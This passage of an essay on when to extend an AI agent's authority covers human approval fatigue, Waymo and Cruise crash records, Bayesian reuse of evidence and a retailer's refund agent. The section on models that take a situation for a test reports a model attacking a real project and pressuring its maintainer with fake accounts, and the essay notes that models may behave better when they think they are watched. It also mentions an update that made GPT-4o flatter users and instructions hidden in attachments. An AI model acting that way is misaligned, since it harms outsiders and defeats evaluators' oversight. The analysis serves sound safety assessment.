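People may approve more as they gain experience because they have learned when the agent is reliable, or because they have become used to clicking "yes". Either would produce the rise in automatic approval that Anthropic found.

More recent figures suggest that users approve requests out of habit, at least when the requests are routine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 3% of requests to carry out a single action and 39% of whole plans. The low rate for single actions doesn't by itself prove carelessness, since most of those actions were probably safe. Users may have thought more about plans because plans came up less often and gave them a real choice, though a person can also reject a harmless plan as a matter of taste.

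A better test is to plant a known mistake. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one approval request with a request to run a plainly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

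Anthropic was about to replace manual approval with an automated check as the default. The check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the check missed, so adding them to it would have raised the share caught by about half a percentage point.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so a deleted file would not have hurt them. The decline during sessions may also be partly because the people who clicked fastest saw the most requests. Still, even the early figure is very low. In real use, a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, which suggests that many users saw approval as an obstacle.

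The two explanations can both be true. An experienced programmer may be good at noticing that an agent has misunderstood a task, but still read commands carelessly after reviewing dozens in an afternoon. Anthropic's study of experience doesn't show how much each explanation contributes, because it counts interruptions but not the mistakes that users missed. Planting mistakes and comparing how often new and experienced users catch them would give a much clearer answer.

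The difference matters to the retailer because *R* depends partly on employees' alertness. The agent with a reliability of 97.1% makes 100 mistakes a day, 72 of them among the 600 decisions that employees review. To reach 95% success on those 600, employees have to catch 42 of the 72 mistakes, or 58%, without overturning any correct decisions. If they caught only 13.6%, as the testers did, 90 mistakes a day would reach customers instead of 58, and reliability would fall to 95.5%.

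The override rate puts an upper limit on how many mistakes employees are catching, and checking it takes no extra work. If they change only 3% of the 600 daily decisions, they catch at most 18 of the 72 mistakes. A falling override rate is therefore a poor reason to give the agent more authority, unless audits show that its mistakes have fallen too.

The retailer can measure the catch rate by adding five deliberately wrong suggestions to the review queue each day and blocking any payment that results. After a month it would have 150 test cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about eight percentage points. If employees catch fewer than 58%, the retailer could ask them to decide before they see the agent's suggestion, or give each of them fewer requests to review. Until the rate recovers, the agent should go back to drafting, with employees making every decision themselves.

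## Whether a past record still counts when conditions change

Suppose the refund agent has paid 100,000 refunds of up to $50 without a serious failure, and the retailer wants to raise the limit to $500. The agent would then handle refunds for more expensive goods, and fraudsters would have more to gain. If the retailer also lets it change customers' bank details, the agent has no record for that action. Each increase in the agent's authority has this problem, because the retailer justifies it with evidence collected under narrower authority.

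Driverless cars are the most complete precedent. Their developers first removed the safety driver and then took the cars to new cities, while regulators counted the crashes.

### How Waymo extends its service

Waymo began testing on public roads in 2009. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that the company's cars had driven over 20 million miles, most of them with a trained operator who could take over, and had made their first trip without one in 2015. In an early application to run cars without test drivers, Waymo cited 5 million miles on public roads, more than a billion simulated miles a year and thousands of other tests.

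Five million miles of driving could not have shown much about serious crashes. On comparable streets in Phoenix, human drivers have about one serious-injury crash per 10 million miles, so an average driver would have a 61% chance of driving 5 million miles without one. The software had also changed during those miles, and an operator had been there to prevent crashes. The case for removing the operator therefore had to rest largely on simulation, closed-course tests and engineering analysis.

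Waymo has since published its approval process in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025). Each approval covers a particular combination of software, hardware and vehicle in particular places. The company reviews twelve criteria. One compares the predicted crash rate with that of human drivers, and another tests whether the car is as good as an alert human at avoiding collisions caused by other road users. Others cover traffic rules, blocked traffic, cyberattacks and the handling of known faults. The person responsible for each method writes a report, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides.

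Waymo sets its targets before each review, as the retailer does on its criteria sheet, but Favarò and colleagues do not publish those targets. No single criterion is formally decisive, although one event has sometimes been enough to block a release. An outsider therefore can't tell how narrowly a version passed.

The board also decides how a release proceeds. It can exclude driving in dense fog, start with part of the fleet, cap the total mileage, and allow fewer miles in a city that Waymo knows less well. In California, the state must also approve the operating area, and a Waymo filing includes a map of the area approved in November 2025.

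Waymo uses tests of the new version as evidence, along with any driving data from earlier versions that it still considers relevant. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which earlier data to include.

### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five areas without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

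| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo's reduction in crashes with injuries, compared with human drivers, varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 such crashes where human drivers would have had 404. In front-to-rear collisions, it had 88 where human drivers would have had 169. The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the intervals treat the human rates as exact.

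Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its comparison with human drivers in June. Its cars have driven 8.6 million miles there with about seven injury crashes, and human drivers would have had about 56 over the same distance, so the overall reduction clearly extends to the new city. Waymo also lists a 100% reduction in serious injuries in Atlanta, but this is weaker evidence because human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none.

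Critics point out that the comparison includes drunk drivers and old cars in the human figures and doesn't adjust for the time of day. The age of the cars seems to matter little. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 insurance paper, describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models. The effect of drunk driving is harder to remove because nobody has a good count of the miles that sober people drive.

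Waymo raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to account for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The company has an interest in the result, but it takes its crash counts from reports it must file with the federal government, and anyone can download the data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Its findings are consistent with large reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes, though this method can't measure crash rates.

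It is still unclear how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on fatal crashes. Their total mileage is close to the 275 million miles that RAND calculated self-driving cars would need to show they are at least as safe as human drivers, but that figure assumes no fatalities. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a separate result on fatal crashes. Quartz (2026) also reports the objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. This doesn't weaken the result for those roads, but it limits what the record can show about others.

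### Freeways, school buses and a pedestrian under the car

The comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo had driven too few miles on them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that its cars had eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, 2026, and three more on November 9. There were no injuries or collisions, so a count of crashes would have missed the problem. California barred the cars from its freeways because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 vehicles. For now, its remedy is to keep them off freeways. The record on city streets was still valid, but it gave little evidence about how the cars would handle closed freeway lanes, because city streets have few closed lanes with traffic passing at 65 miles an hour.

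A software change can also work less well than expected. Waymo's cars had been passing school buses that were stopped with their red lights flashing, and by November 17, 2025, the company had installed a fix on every affected vehicle. A year later, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was installed (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)).

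Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but that doesn't prove the fix made no difference. In the four cities with figures for both dates, Waymo drove about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026, more than half its total for all earlier years. With so much more driving, incidents could have become rarer per mile even though most came after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Still, a fix that worked as intended should have left very few incidents.

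In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, but it was the wrong response in this rare case, with a person under the car. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted its driverless service nationwide.

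Tesla is expanding from a much shorter record. It began offering rides in June 2025 with 10 to 12 supervised cars. By early September 2026, it had passed one million miles without a supervisor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On December 2, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, a total that may include supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). The fleet now has more than 1,300 vehicles, mostly in Texas and Florida, and some have no steering wheel or pedals. In October, Waymo was still driving about seven times as many miles a week (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

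Even if all 10 million miles were unsupervised, they would be too few to show much about serious injuries. At the average human rate in Waymo's cities, about two serious-injury crashes would be expected over that distance. Waymo's much longer record can't substitute for Tesla's own, because the two companies use different software and sensors.

### How much an old record is worth

Conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method from the section on trouble-free cases, lets an organization give the old record partial weight after a change. Zhao and colleagues apply it to a car that moves to a new city or receives new software.

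The assessor needs two beliefs. With probability θ, the old version's failure rate is at most ε. With probability φ, the new version is no worse than the old one. After *a* clean cases with the old version and *b* with the new one, the worst-case confidence that the new version's failure rate is at most *p* is

*G* / [*G* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ᵃ⁺ᵇ + (1 − φ)(1 − *p*)ᵇ],

where *G* = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)ᵃ⁺ᵇ. This version of the formula assumes that the old failure rate could be practically zero, and it works only if φ + θ is greater than 1.

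*G* represents the possibility that both versions are good. The second term of the denominator covers the possibility that both are bad, which every clean case makes less likely. The third covers the possibility that the old version is almost perfect and the new one is bad. The old record can't reduce this term, because an almost perfect old version would have produced a clean record anyway.

In their example, the car has driven 69 million miles in the first city without a fatality, just enough to satisfy an assessor who was already 90% sure that it was very safe. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no worse, the car needs no further miles there. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. That is more than the 69 million required in the first city, because the assessor started with a strong belief about the car's safety there but knows about the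 second city only by comparison with the first.

The retailer can do the same calculation when it replaces the model inside its agent. Suppose it was 90% sure that the old version disclosed customer data at most once in 10,000 requests, and then saw 3,000 requests without a disclosure. It wants to be 95% confident that the new version's rate is below 1 in 1,000.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New clean requests needed |
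|---|---|
| 99% or more | 0 |
| 95% | 560 |
| 90% | 1,350 |
| 80% | 2,240 |
| 50% | 3,860 |

A longer old record can even increase the number of new clean requests needed. A retailer that is 90% sure needs about 1,350 if the old record has 3,000 clean requests, and about 4,290 if it has 30,000. An agent that disclosed data once in 10,000 requests would probably have done so at least once in 30,000, so the old version was probably better than that. In the worst case, this makes it more likely that the new version is worse than the old one.

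*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) also lets the assessor hold a separate belief about the new setting. In its example from August 2026, a car that drove in a city in winter keeps driving into summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no worse. For each season, the assessor is also 80% sure that the car fails at most once in 10,000 situations. With these beliefs, 1,000 winter situations without a failure replace about 120 summer ones.

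The exchange rate of roughly eight to one is only an illustration, since it depends on the chosen probabilities and the short paper omits the proof. It also covers only a change of setting with the same software. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to future work. Still, the assessor in the example can give a good reason for "no worse" by counting rainy days and dark hours. Such a reason is much harder to find for a new model.

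### Whether a new agent is no worse

Many organizations build their agent on another company's model, which that company regularly replaces. The new model is usually better on average, but the formula applies only if it is no worse on the particular failure in question. A new version of the refund agent could cut ordinary mistakes from 20 a day to 12 but be easier to talk into revealing an address. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users had also looked good in A/B tests.

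The retailer can roughly estimate φ from its own history. If 19 of its last 20 updates were no worse, then under the uniform prior the next one has a 20/22, or 91%, chance of being no worse. But the retailer can judge those updates only by mistakes common enough to measure. It may not know whether any of them raised the rate of disclosures from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5,000.

Copies of an agent also share its faults. The retailer employs about nine people to decide refunds. If each has a 5% chance of misunderstanding a new return policy, and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all nine misunderstand it is about 2 in a trillion. With nine copies of one agent, it is 5%. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the agent's can all come at once, and no colleague is likely to notice them. Running more copies therefore adds cases to the record without adding independent decision-makers.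 Waymo had to recall its whole fleet over closed lanes because its cars shared a fault. But a repair that works also reaches every copy, while the retailer would have to retrain its employees one at a time.

Outsiders may also try to manipulate an agent, and wider authority gives them more reason to. Suppose a fraudster needs $1,000 worth of effort to find a wording that tricks the agent, and can use it three times before the retailer notices. The fraud would bring in only $150 under a $50 limit, so it isn't worth attempting, but it would bring in $15,000 under a $5,000 limit. A clean record under the lower limit may therefore mean only that nobody tried. New tools can also expose an agent to attacks that its earlier record doesn't cover, such as instructions hidden in a document once it starts reading attachments. Manipulation is less of a problem for a Waymo car, because other drivers make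 mistakes around it but few study it for weaknesses they can profit from.

### When a model takes the situation for a test

A model may also behave differently when it treats a situation as a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off, so the test doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

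The institute published its analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in October. Its researchers replayed the scenario with several models. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent, although when asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less and more often said they were being tested.

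The first of those two changes is encouraging, but the second makes it harder to interpret. Suppose a model attacks in 10% of the runs it believes are real and in none of the runs it believes are tests. If it recognizes 20% of runs as tests, researchers will see attacks in 8% of all runs. If a later version recognizes 80% as tests, they will see attacks in 2%, even though it would behave the same in real use. The newer models may well have improved. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often the models attack when they believe the situation is real, which is hard because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

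A test can also make a model look worse than it would be in production, because a model that thinks nothing is real may do things it would not do to an actual person. But if this fully explained the July attacks, information that the target was real should have reduced them, at least if the model believed it.

For the retailer, this makes a clean record from live requests more valuable than one from staged tests. But it can't rely on live requests alone, because it has to test a new permission before granting it. If the test accounts all belong to "Jane Test" and every order is for exactly $100, the agent may treat those requests differently from real ones. The retailer can base staged requests on real orders, with the names changed, and check whether the agent decides them the same way as matching live ones. Close agreement on ordinary refunds is reassuring, but it doesn't show what the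 agent would do with a rare opportunity to cause harm.

### What to add to the record

Limits enforced outside the agent are the most useful addition, because evidence about them still applies when the model changes. A payment system that rejects refunds above $500 will do so whichever model sends the request. Zhao and colleagues argue similarly that if a car's simple safety system stays the same, the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while the driving software changes. The retailer still has to check that the agent can't get around the limit, for example by issuing gift cards.

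It should also test the newly permitted actions directly. Before raising the limit to $500, it could give the agent staged claims for laptops and sofas, and pay people to try to trick it. These tests find faults, but they don't measure the failure rate, because the mix of cases differs from real use. Fixing the faults may not help much either. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation, so a team could repair hundreds of them without customers noticing a difference.

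The retailer therefore needs a new trial on real requests at each step to estimate the failure rate. Old cases can shorten the trial if they resemble the new ones, so the retailer should record the agent's version, its payment limit and the type of request with every decision. Salako and Muhammad describe such a log for cars, which would let an assessor select cases such as daytime city driving on dry roads with one software version. If the retailer has only a total of 100,000 clean refunds, it can't tell how many involved furniture or the current model.

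Outside assessors can help because the people who run a project usually want it to grow. At Waymo, the team that writes the formal safety argument is separate from the people who carry out the tests, but both work for the company. NHTSA and the California authorities, which acted on the school buses and the freeways, are independent of it. Outsiders still depend on the information they can get, as the dispute over Cruise's disclosures shows. An assessor of the refund agent should see the decision log itself rather than the project team's summary, and be paid the same fee whatever the finding.

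### What too much caution costs

Requiring new evidence after every change also does harm if the system is better than what it replaces. Waymo cites a RAND study that modeled the release of driverless cars and found that releasing them when they are only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo's figures imply about 20 fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 310 fewer with any injury, for every 100 million miles that its cars drive in place of average human drivers. If an assessor who was 80% sure that the cars would do no worse in Atlanta had still required 170 million miles there first, about 20 times the distance Waymo has driven in the city, the service would still be years from opening, and people would have kept having the crashes it prevents.

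This argument for expanding is strong on city streets, where there is good evidence of a benefit, but much weaker on freeways, where nobody yet knows whether the cars are safer. Expanding too early can also delay the benefits. Cruise never resumed driverless passenger service, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

The retailer can calculate how much its caution costs. Suppose a mistake on a refund of $50 to $500 costs $200 on average, and the agent would halve the staff's 2% error rate. With 380 such requests a day, the agent would save $760 a day. An eight-day trial in shadow mode gives up about $6,000 of those savings, which is a reasonable price for finding out whether a new model approves every refund request. Never raising the limit, on the grounds that no record is long enough, would cost about $277,000 a year. Repeating the full trial after a change to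 the wording of the agent's greeting would cost another $6,000, and the retailer would learn very little from it. For a change that small, it could rerun the stored requests and watch the first day's audits.
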